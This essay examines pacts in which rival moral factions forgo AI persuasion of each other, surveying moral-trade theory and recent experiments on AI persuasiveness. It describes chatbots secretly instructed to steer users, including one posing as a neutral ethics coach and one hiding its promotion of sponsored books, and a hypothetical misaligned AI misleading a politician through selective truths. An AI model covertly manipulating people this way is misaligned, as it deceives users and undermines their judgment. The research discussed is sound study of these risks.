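# Agreements Between Rival Moral Factions Not to Use Powerful AI Persuasion on Each Other

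## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A restraint agreement is a pact in which groups that want different futures each give up specified uses of AI persuasion on the other's members. AI persuasion means using an AI system to move people towards a belief, value or action that someone has chosen in advance. The proposal draws on a theory from moral philosophy about how people who disagree over right and wrong can still make deals that both sides consider improvements. It also draws on a worry among AI researchers that competition for power will settle humanity's values before humanity has thought them through.

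A value faction is a group whose members share moral aims for the future that conflict with another group's aims. For example, a growth faction might want happy lives to fill the reachable universe, while a preservation faction wants most of it left untouched because it believes worlds without people matter in their own right. If both have capable AI, each could use it to persuade the other's members, one conversation at a time, until enough of them change sides.

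Both factions are plausible. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that advanced technology could sustain a huge population of happy people across the accessible universe, so every year of delay forgoes lives worth living (though he concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed). The preservation view is related to a milder proposal in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), which would limit development to one eighth of the Solar System, mainly because exponential growth uses up resources so quickly. The threat of conversion is also credible. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), shifts in people's moral judgments persisted for 14 days after short conversations with a chatbot. Superpersuasion, a hypothetical ability to change people's views far more reliably than any human or present AI can,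 would make this threat considerably greater.

The factions could divide the universe between them. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, imagines a deal in which one group shapes the Milky Way to its taste and another takes all the other galaxies. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that the shares in a compromise will reflect each side's power, roughly its probability of winning if the two fought on. If so, even a faction that intends to compromise later can gain a larger share by converting the other side's members, who bring votes, money and labour.

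In the simplest form of the restraint agreement, the growth faction and the preservation faction would each promise not to use its AI to convert the other's supporters.

### Trade between people who disagree about morality

Moral trade is an exchange between parties with different moral views, each of whom believes it will improve the world or help them better meet their own duties. The standard treatment is *Moral Trade*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2015). His formal definition, "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views", is a little wider, since it also covers a vegetarian who simply pays someone to stop eating meat. Ord calls an exchange that both parties see as a moral improvement pure moral trade, and a pact between the two factions would be an example.

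His example of offsetting donations comes closest to the persuasion case. Rebecca defends the right to bear arms and plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting a gun control bill. Her colleague Christopher plans to give the same amount to a charity supporting it. An onlooker points out that the two gifts would roughly cancel out, and that both donors think well of Oxfam. Each would rather give their own $1,000 to their side of the fight, but both prefer $2,000 for Oxfam to $1,000 for each side, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead.

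The deal can still work if the planned gifts are unequal or the two donors disagree somewhat about whose campaign is more effective. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, each donor could redirect $1,000 to Oxfam and he could still give $9,000 to his campaign. If each thinks their own side gets twice as much out of a dollar, each values the two opposed $1,000 gifts at a net $500 to their own side. The alternative is $2,000 for Oxfam, so the trade makes sense if a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to the campaign. If each believes their own side is *r* times as effective, a dollar to Oxfam has to be worth more than (1 − 1/*r*)/2 of a dollar to the campaign. When *r* = 1, any positive value is enough, and as *r* grows, the threshold rises towards one half.

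The same reasoning applies when AI campaigns take the place of the cheques. If each faction has a million members and each campaign converts a tenth of its targets, both factions still have a million members afterwards and the balance of power is unchanged, but 200,000 people hold convictions that an opponent's system steered them into. Both factions have also paid for computing power, and probably for counter-persuasion, which is meant to protect their own members from the other side's persuasion or win them back. If both call off their campaigns, the balance stays the same and the resources go to a shared aim that takes the place of Oxfam, such as making sure that no accident with advanced technology destroys the future that either faction wants.

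As in any trade, each faction will compare the offer with what it expects if there is no agreement, which Ord calls the default. A faction that expects to win the contest of persuasion will therefore want more before it signs. Ord notes in passing that people may overrate their own campaign because they think their arguments are stronger and so more likely to gain traction. This is a complication for trades over donations, but it is central to agreements about persuasion, because nearly every committed member of a value faction believes that the faction's arguments are the stronger ones.

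The comparison is also imperfect because Rebecca keeps her convictions whatever happens to the bill, whereas a conversion campaign tries to change the convictions by which a faction judges the pact. A preservationist converted by the growth faction's AI will approve of the campaign in retrospect. If her later approval counted, no successful campaign could have wronged or harmed her faction by its own values, so the factions have to assess the pact by the values they hold when they sign it.

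Donation offsetting has little track record. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge set out to match Republican against Democratic donations and send the matched money to charities. It went offline before any trade took place, presumably over unresolved questions of election law. Its founder had asked the Federal Election Commission for advice, and the commissioners split 3–3. Tomasik, who quotes a version of the idea that Ord floated in 2008, wonders why nothing of the kind has caught on. Each side may be overconfident about its effectiveness per dollar, or may want to look confident. The weaker side may not want to admit its weakness by accepting any rate other than one to one. Some donors may care more about showing which side they are on than about changing policy. All of these problems could also affect a pact on persuasion, especially the last, because a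 faction that stops trying to convert outsiders may look to its own members as if it has stopped believing.

### Two kinds of trust

Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade, and he distinguishes two kinds of trust. One kind, factual trust, is confidence that the other party is doing what it promised. In his example, Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty in return for her friend Paul becoming a vegetarian, and neither is there to see the other do it. They can ask for receipts, end the deal if one of them cheats, or put money in escrow that a cheater would forfeit. Regular checks make the deal a repeated game, which gives both a reason to keep it going.

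Compliance with the factions' pact would be harder to verify than a donation, which leaves a receipt. A preservationist's private conversation with an AI system leaves nothing that her faction can routinely ask to inspect. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad and so remove the problem of mistrust, but the factions would need their pact before anyone has such a system, or at least before anyone has used one to persuade.

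Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party would not have done the same thing anyway. Perhaps Paul was about to give up meat regardless, in which case Victoria gets nothing from the trade. Contract law can't settle this, and even Paul may not know what he would have done. Ord observes that friends run into this problem because they already want to please each other, whereas nobody suspects a greengrocer of planning to give the vegetables away. The rival factions are more like the greengrocer, since each has an obvious motive to convert the other's members. But a faction gives up nothing by signing if its AI persuades badly or its members would have refused on principle to use it. Ord also warns of perverse incentives, such as someone with no moral objection to meat starting to eat it in the hope that others will pay him to stop. A faction could likewise build a persuasion system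 mainly to collect concessions for shelving it.

### Deliberation and competition

Ord grants that opposed charities do some good that both sides recognise, such as educating the public, but he expects this good to be small compared with the value of the donation. That assumption is much less safe for persuasion, because some of what the growth faction's AI would tell preservationists is true, new to them and worth hearing.

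In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished deliberation from competition. Deliberation covers thinking about what we want, learning about the world, talking with one another and resolving disagreements. Competition covers making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns and advertisements, and fighting wars. Deliberation, when it goes well, leads people to views they really believe, while competition pushes them to become the kind of people who can win and to adopt whichever ideologies spread best. Christiano feared that AI would speed up competition until it derailed deliberation.

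His remedy was to decouple the two. Alice and Bob, his stand-ins for any two parties who disagree, could keep competing but try to keep the competition from affecting what they conclude about their values. A complete pause in competition would also work, but it would mean halting any economic development that might later give one of them an edge, which is a lot to ask. AI might make decoupling easier. If Alice and Bob each have an AI system that earns money for them and keeps them safe, they can think at their own pace and later tell the systems how to use what they earned.

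Persuasion undermines this arrangement because it is part of both activities. Alice and Bob need to talk to reconcile what they want, learn what the other knows, and hear the case for a view from someone who takes it seriously. But talking also lets each of them filter the facts, mislead, and play on the other's fears and biases. Worse, the prospect of manipulation (influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment) gives each a motive to get smarter faster than they would like, if necessary by relying on AI systems they don't trust. An AI system can guard Bob's money without cutting him off from anything he needs to think, but if it blocked everything Alice says, he would lose information and arguments he needs.

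The same sentence can be ordinary argument or the kind of AI persuasion the agreement would ban, depending on how it is chosen and delivered. A growth supporter might tell a preservationist that an empty galaxy contains nobody who could enjoy it, and she thinks it over. An AI system might instead pick that sentence from thousands because it has learned that she is lonely, and deliver it in the voice of a friend at the end of a bad week.

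Christiano outlined the restraint agreement as one possible response, alongside long periods of deliberating apart. Alice and Bob could try to agree not to race ahead and not to engage in some kinds of manipulation. A whole society could adopt similar norms, or divide into communities with internal agreements. He offered the idea without much confidence, since he expected it all to be messy and doubted that anyone could fully separate deliberation from competition. He also expected resistance from people who have a lot of money to spend on advertising, or whose positions sound best in a shouting match. They lose something when persuasion is restricted and may use their advantage while they still have it. The growth faction is in that position if people are more easily persuaded to want happy lives than empty planets.

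This makes the date of signing important. Christiano pointed out that Alice and Bob would both have welcomed an early promise of mutual respect, made while neither knew who would end up with the power, and that the chance disappears once they find out. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* compares deals made before a rapid growth in AI abilities to insurance, where a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy only until lightning strikes the house. The drawback of early deals is that the parties sign before they have had the chance to reflect and understand more. The case for signing a persuasion pact early still looks strong to the extent that the factions are unsure whose AI will persuade better, because once the growth faction knows that its AI does, it has much less to gain from restraint.

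Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose earlier comments had inspired much of Christiano's thinking on persuasion, replied that in a sane civilisation a great many people would already be studying how to make and enforce such agreements, including how to define what counts as manipulation. He put the actual number at "approximately zero". Christiano was more optimistic about the outcome but agreed that the subject was surprisingly neglected. They also compared guesses about how much of the future's potential value humanity will lose by deliberating badly. Dai thought the loss would easily be more than half. Christiano guessed perhaps 10 percent from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 percent from harder ones. Neither had data, but even the lower guess is a very large loss.

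The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out its values before making irreversible decisions about the far future, such as what to do with other galaxies. The philosopher William MacAskill, who introduced the idea in 2018, spoke of perhaps 10,000 years of debate. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, has the impression that thinkers in the field now seriously consider a reflection of weeks or months, because AI would do much of the work.

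If the growth and preservation factions enter such a period with their AI systems ready to use, much depends on what they have promised each other. Would each give up all AI conversations with the other's members, or only those that bypass their judgment? Who gains if one faction's AI is more persuasive, or if both factions think theirs is? Do the factions already owe each other this restraint out of respect, so that there is nothing to trade and each must hold back even if the other does not? What can each verify about the other's compliance? And what happens to moral learning if a pact that blocks manipulation also blocks the argument that would have shown one of the factions it was wrong?

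## How persuasive AI is in experiments and in ordinary use

AI systems now change more minds than expert humans do when people have agreed to talk with them. The measured effects are much smaller in ordinary use, where nobody has to listen. The growth and preservation factions would need to know both results before deciding what to give up.

### Contests with expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments that they preregistered by recording their plans before collecting data. In all, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A comparison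 group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders were 132 ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament that had started with 1,154 contestants, 56 elite debaters, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Most of the persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, moved people about 13 points further than the non-political chat did, more than any human group managed.

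| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Averages could hide a few gifted individuals, so the researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader except the canvassers. The most persuasive, a debater with extra coaching, had an effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI systems' average. A value faction would probably care most about conversions. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups.

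The fourth experiment involved real money. Participants talked with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Relative to the comparison group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. These are tiny sums, and nobody knows whether the AI would have the same lead if the choice were about a large donation or a vote.

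Most of the effect had faded when the team followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. On donations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect after about four and a half months. An earlier large experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month. The two experiments used different models and topics, but together they suggest that a single conversation loses more than half its effect within weeks and most of the rest within a year. A single conversation is therefore a poor way to change minds permanently, though it may be a good way to influence a vote held a few days later. Hackenburg's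 team did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

### Speed, volume and truth

The researchers gave 43 of the debaters a rematch. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, reread their old conversations with notes on how far each conversation had moved the other person, and looked up what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about 1 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

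When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the coached debaters' pace and reply length, its lead over them disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points. Without these limits, the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

The likely explanation is the number of factual claims a persuader can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no bearing on whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up.

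This evidence is partly correlational, and the slowdown changed length, speed and the number of claims at once. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular reader, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Factions writing a pact would have reason to treat these differently, because a reader learns something by finding the argument she needed, but not by being impressed by the length of a list.

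AI arguments can move people towards the truth. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with an AI that argued against it. Average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. The study then removed possible causes of the drop one at a time. An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered confidence by only 3.8 points. An AI that aimed to inform rather than persuade did as well as the original, and so did one whose conversation was presented to participants as a debate. In a second experiment, confidence fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated, and 23 percent of those who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning against it.

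One result seems to conflict with the importance of volume. Halving the length of the AI's replies, which cut the number of claims by about a third, did not detectably weaken the effect on conspiracy beliefs. But that experiment could only detect differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the total effect, and Hackenburg's slowdown cut the number of claims by two thirds. One good counterexample may also be enough to discredit a conspiracy theory, whereas a view about policy usually rests on many considerations.

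AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it and had permission to lie. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and participants rated the AI that promoted it as more informative than the one that argued against it. However, large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the theory, and telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting one.

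An accuracy rule would help the two factions less than it helps with conspiracy theories, because the factions disagree mainly about values. The growth faction's AI could make only true statements about how many happy lives a galaxy could support and leave out everything a preservationist would want to weigh against those lives.

### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what people would talk about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose the topics themselves. They built a general-purpose assistant resembling ChatGPT or Claude and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's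 view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation gave a natural opening. The other users had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely views are spread), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a vote on the question, covert persuasion would shift the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

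The main limit was how few users encountered the topic. The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, although the researchers had picked it because it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across it. The researchers then added an economics story to each user's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, but by the end 40 percent had never seen basic income mentioned. Other topics would have been even harder to bring up, since users raised abortion in only 0.04 percent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 percent.

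Reaching everybody would not have closed the gap, though. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people who were reached, so full coverage at the same strength would only have doubled the overall result. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how little each conversation said about basic income. The sentences that mentioned it came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many of these arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within 24 hours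 of the survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the figure for everyone, but the researchers only looked for this pattern afterwards.

Users were slightly more likely than people who had the ordinary assistant to rate theirs as biased and as trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would presumably persuade more people and also alienate more of them. A faction might be more willing than a company to alienate users, and it could train a model specifically to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not do.

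Covert steering works much better when people have come to the AI to make a decision. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose one to keep, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked the sponsored books higher, 22.4 percent of people chose one. The share was 26.8 percent with a chatbot that only listed the sponsored books first, and 61.2 percent when the researchers told the chatbot to steer people towards them.

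Only 22.3 percent of the people in that last group reported noticing any bias. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, 14.6 percent noticed, and 40.7 percent still chose a sponsored book. Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, but still much more persuasive than the search engine. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people who preferred their book to a dollar in cash fell by only about 5 percentage points.

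A preservationist who asks an assistant which environmental charity to support, or how to vote on a treaty about mining the Moon, is in a similar position to the e-book shoppers. She has raised the subject herself and wants a recommendation, so the AI doesn't have to wait for a chance to persuade her. Choosing an e-book is a smaller matter, though, and most people have no convictions about which one they ought to read.

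Warning people that an AI is trying to persuade them probably weakens the effect somewhat but leaves much of it in place, though it isn't clear how much a warning helps. Telling shoppers that a chatbot would promote some books, and labelling those books "Sponsored", reduced the share who chose one from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. In *Just the Facts*, an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, people who knew that the AI would try to change their minds moved almost as far as those who didn't. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing the intent to persuade weakened the effect on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points on the issue where it helped least, while a label alone did little. These results are compatible, since the experiment on conspiracy beliefs was too small to detect a drop of 2 points.

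Political campaigns have also struggled to get people to talk with AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that had an AI chatbot text voters. Only 1.7 percent replied, and of those only 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more. He also notes that Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. The reply rate is better evidence than the polling, which is weak because AI-generated advertisements don't involve a conversation with an AI and polls can miss for many other reasons.

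The difficulty of reaching people also limits how cheap AI persuasion can be. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that an AI campaign would spend $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The AI's labour costs almost nothing, so much of that spending must go toward getting people's attention.

### Moral views and rival persuaders

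The factions would be fighting over values, but only a handful of experiments, most of them small, have measured how AI affects people's moral views.

The study closest to the factions' dispute is *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It used two chatbots built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One reasoned from moral rules and duties, and the other from whatever would produce the most well-being overall, as much of the case for growth does. In the first of two experiments, 124 people each discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots, and their answers shifted towards that chatbot's principles. Two weeks later, most of the shift remained. The shift towards duties had partly faded, while the shift towards maximising well-being showed no measurable decline. The participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered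 the verdicts they reached with the chatbot. In a second experiment, the shifts carried over into people's views on contested social policies, which suggests that the influence went beyond remembered verdicts.

The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the experiment whose effects lasted 14 days, was told to pose as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" while pushing each person's rating of a wrongful act up if it started low and down if it started high, without revealing the direction. A faction could easily copy this set-up, and its targets would have little reason to suspect persuasion.

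After reading an AI's counterargument, about a third of participants in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reversed their judgment on whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The experiment didn't compare the AI with human persuaders, so a counterargument from a person might have been just as persuasive.

Committed members may be harder to persuade than these averages suggest. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, found that chatbots appealing to political values changed attitudes overall. Judging from the conversations, people with moderate views seemed easiest to convince, while some with more extreme views held firm. In *Just the Facts*, even the firmest believers in conspiracy theories shifted their views, but evidence can refute a conspiracy theory in a way that it can't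 refute a belief about the value of untouched planets. If moral conviction does make people more resistant, the factions would mostly be competing for each other's less committed members.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which the same person hears AI advocates for both sides at once. This is a serious gap, since the two factions would create that situation. The comparison with Rebecca and Christopher's donations assumes that two opposed campaigns roughly cancel, which is still a guess for AI persuasion. In the nearest evidence, Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could undo the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory. That is mildly encouraging for counter-persuasion, but in that case the facts supported the correction. When two AI systems make equally accurate cases for different values, the listener might end up where she started, stay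 with whichever she heard first, or stop listening to both.

### Whether superpersuasion is coming

People often confuse the persuasiveness measured in experiments with superpersuasion, a hypothetical ability that would have to be far more reliable. Clark (2026) put the word "Superpersuasion" in the headline of *Import AI 462*, the issue of the AI research newsletter that covered Hackenburg's experiments. Those experiments show that AI is better than expert strangers at changing minds by text. But about half of the people who began as opponents were still not supporters after talking to the AI, and most of the average shift was gone within a year.

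The simplest reason to expect AI to become more persuasive is the recent trend. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots* (2025), a conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models in August 2025 and found that, on immigration, they were more persuasive than a video of a human advocate. The first of the contests with elite debaters began that October. These studies used different opponents and topics, so they can't give a precise rate of improvement, but they clearly show that AI is becoming more persuasive.

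*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, argues that an AI could be very persuasive without being a brilliant talker, because people would trust it and rely on it for information. In its example, a busy politician's AI gives her excellent advice for months, then falsely tells her that a longtime adviser is working against her. She has good reason to believe it, because it has usually been right and ignoring it has hurt her before. Her staff rely on AI too, so what they tell her seems to confirm the story. If she asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI picks out the weakest. It hardly needs to lie, since it can highlight some true things and leave out others. The essay suggests that an AI could get most people to accept something surprising and somewhat outside the range of normal opinion, but not that it could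 convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

A second AI might expose the first, but the essay gives reasons to doubt this too. The politician might come to distrust both systems, side with the one she likes better, or dismiss the whole thing as a glitch. If she stops trusting AI altogether, she may lose out to rivals who still trust it.

The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* adds that persuasion today is limited by how much time persuaders can spend with each person. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, but no campaign can supply a friend for every voter. AI companions could fill that role, even if they were no more persuasive per hour than a person.

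The same essay also gives one of the better reasons for doubt. Our ancestors would have done badly if a short talk with an untrustworthy stranger could easily change how they acted on important matters, so evolution should have made people resistant to such persuasion. The limited attention Simon described is another obstacle, and the results of Velez and colleagues support this. Bigger models may not help much either. A study of 24 models, described on Bocconi University's website, found that increasing model size brought diminishing gains in the persuasiveness of single written messages. Training a model to persuade people also requires a lot of human feedback, which is slow and expensive to collect.

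When Hackenburg limited the AI to human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as coached debaters. This is perhaps the strongest evidence against superpersuasion arriving soon. Without those limits, the AI seems to have won by supplying more material, and people will only read so much. If it had discovered arguments or psychological tricks that no human knows, it should have kept some of its lead under the restriction.

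We can learn little from this evidence about how persuasive an AI would be to someone who has relied on it for years. In the experiment with the covert assistant, people had four weeks to get to know it, which is a short time to build trust. Those who trusted it beforehand were swayed somewhat more than those who didn't, though the difference could be due to chance. An AI that can win over almost anyone in one conversation seems unlikely in the near future. A trusted assistant that changes its users' beliefs over several years seems more plausible, and no experiment has run long enough to rule it out.

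### The uses worth giving up now

Factions have the most reason to give up using AI in long one-to-one conversations to convert the other side's members. These conversations have the largest measured effects on political views, and a faction can hold them with everyone who is willing to talk. Because the effects fade, the conversations matter most shortly before a vote, a pledge of money or an irreversible decision. A pact covering only those periods would still remove much of the danger, unless repeated conversations turn out to have lasting effects.

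Hidden steering by an assistant that people have asked for advice is a close second. The evidence comes mainly from studies of shopping and one experiment with a false ethics coach, so it is less certain that such steering would work on deep convictions. But most of the shoppers didn't notice the steering, and people who don't know they have been steered can't complain or ask their own side for a reply.

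With present methods, a faction that used passing remarks by a general-purpose assistant to persuade people would gain perhaps one vote in a hundred and risk annoying the assistant's users. It would lose very little by giving up the practice, but doing so would also achieve little except in a close contest. Mass advertising and unsolicited messages written by AI hardly seem worth negotiating over yet.

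Neither faction has a superpersuasive AI, so neither would lose anything today by promising never to use one. Conversations with existing AI are harder to give up because they seem to persuade largely by supplying information, which is useful to a preservationist who wants to know whether she is right.

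## Which kinds of persuasion the agreement would rule out

The growth and preservation factions need wording that separates the AI persuasion they would give up from the ordinary argument they would keep. The agreement could ban persuasion that uses certain means, has certain effects on the listener, comes from AI above a certain power, was not asked for, or concerns certain subjects. Five cases help test these options. Each involves Ingrid, a member of the preservation faction, and an AI system that works for the growth faction.

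- The chosen argument: the AI gives Ingrid one sound argument, which it picked from thousands because it predicted that this one would convert her.
- The flood: on the evening before a vote, the AI gives her forty true facts in a quarter of an hour, far more than she could check in time.
- The request: Ingrid asks the AI for the best case for growth, and it gives her one.
- The film: the growth faction uses AI to make a moving film about a family on a newly settled planet, and Ingrid cries.
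- The leaning assistant: for years, the assistant she uses for everything words its answers in a way that slightly favours growth.

Most people would probably want a pact to ban the leaning assistant and allow the request and the film. The chosen argument and the flood are harder to judge, because in both of them Ingrid learns something true. The five lines give very different verdicts:

| Line drawn by | Chosen argument | Flood | Request | Film | Leaning assistant |
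|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Allowed | Mostly allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the emotion fits | Banned |
| Effect | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Power | Banned if personalised | Banned | Allowed, but slowed down | Allowed | Mostly allowed |
| Consent | Banned unless she asked | Banned unless she asked | Allowed | Allowed if she chose to watch | Banned |
| Subject | Banned if about values | Allowed | Banned if about values | Banned | Banned only on values |

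### Rival accounts of manipulation

The agreement would most obviously ban manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which define it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

Bypassing reason, in the literal sense, covers only influences that never enter conscious thought, such as subliminal advertising as it is popularly imagined, so it leaves out guilt trips and most other familiar tactics. A looser reading, which counts any influence that isn't rational, covers dressing up for a job interview and asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do.

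An influential definition of manipulation focuses on what the target knows. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define it as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". In one of their examples, friends openly parade fine martinis in front of a man who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. This isn't manipulation, because he knows what they are doing and can weigh it in his decision. In another, friends secretly arrange for him to come across articles about alcohol and weight gain, and he decides to stay sober. The articles may be accurate, and he agrees that he shouldn't drink, but his friends have still manipulated him.

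On this account the leaning assistant is a clear case of manipulation even if everything it tells Ingrid is true, because its influence depends on her assuming that it has no cause to advance. The account has more trouble with open pressure, such as nagging, peer pressure and blatant guilt trips, which people commonly call manipulative even though it hides nothing. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who sees the pressure either can't resist it, in which case it is coercion, or could have resisted and acted on a bad reason. That reply doesn't seem adequate for an AI companion that turns cold whenever Ingrid defends her faction. She could leave, and she knows why it is doing this, but most preservationists would still want the pact to forbid it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a reasonable middle position, treating covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that can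 backfire if regulators rely on it in every case.

Trickery accounts focus on what the influence does to the target's mind. In a 1996 paper, Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards to meet, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. By these standards, Ingrid's tears suit the facts if the film makes her feel the worth of lives that really could exist, but not if it makes her afraid of preservationists who have never threatened anyone.

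But philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether an influence is manipulative. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) discusses accounts that use the influencer's standards, and Noggle's early version judged an influence by what the influencer regards as faulty. On that version, a sincere growth supporter could never manipulate Ingrid by stirring up feelings he shares. Others use an objective standard, but then the factions would have to agree on whether awe at an empty planet is a fitting emotion, which is close to what divides them.

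Pressure accounts cover the cold companion, since they define manipulation as imposing unpleasant consequences that fall short of coercion. Noggle has recently tried to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that both induce mistakes, with pressure working through weakness of will. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work. He thinks cases are more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features of manipulation they have, with no sharp boundary.

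None of these accounts settles whether a pact should rule out the argument the AI chose for Ingrid. The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and the AI picked its argument for its likely effect on her. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing someone without caring whether the method shows them real reasons. The AI's method is manipulative by that test, because it would have picked a bad argument if one had scored higher. But the argument Ingrid received was good, and she would have lost something if a pact had kept it from her. The objection is to how the AI selected the argument, so a pact could require the AI to screen out unsound arguments before ranking the rest.

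### Banning deception and exploited weaknesses

A clause that restricts the means of persuasion might read: "Neither faction will use AI to give the other's members false impressions or to exploit their psychological weaknesses."

The factions wouldn't have to define these terms from scratch. Anthropic's published guidelines for its Claude models rule out creating false impressions, even through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis, misleading implicature". They also rule out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, but allow appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. If the factions borrowed this wording, their pact would ban the assistant that slants its answers through emphasis and allow an honest film that appeals to emotion.

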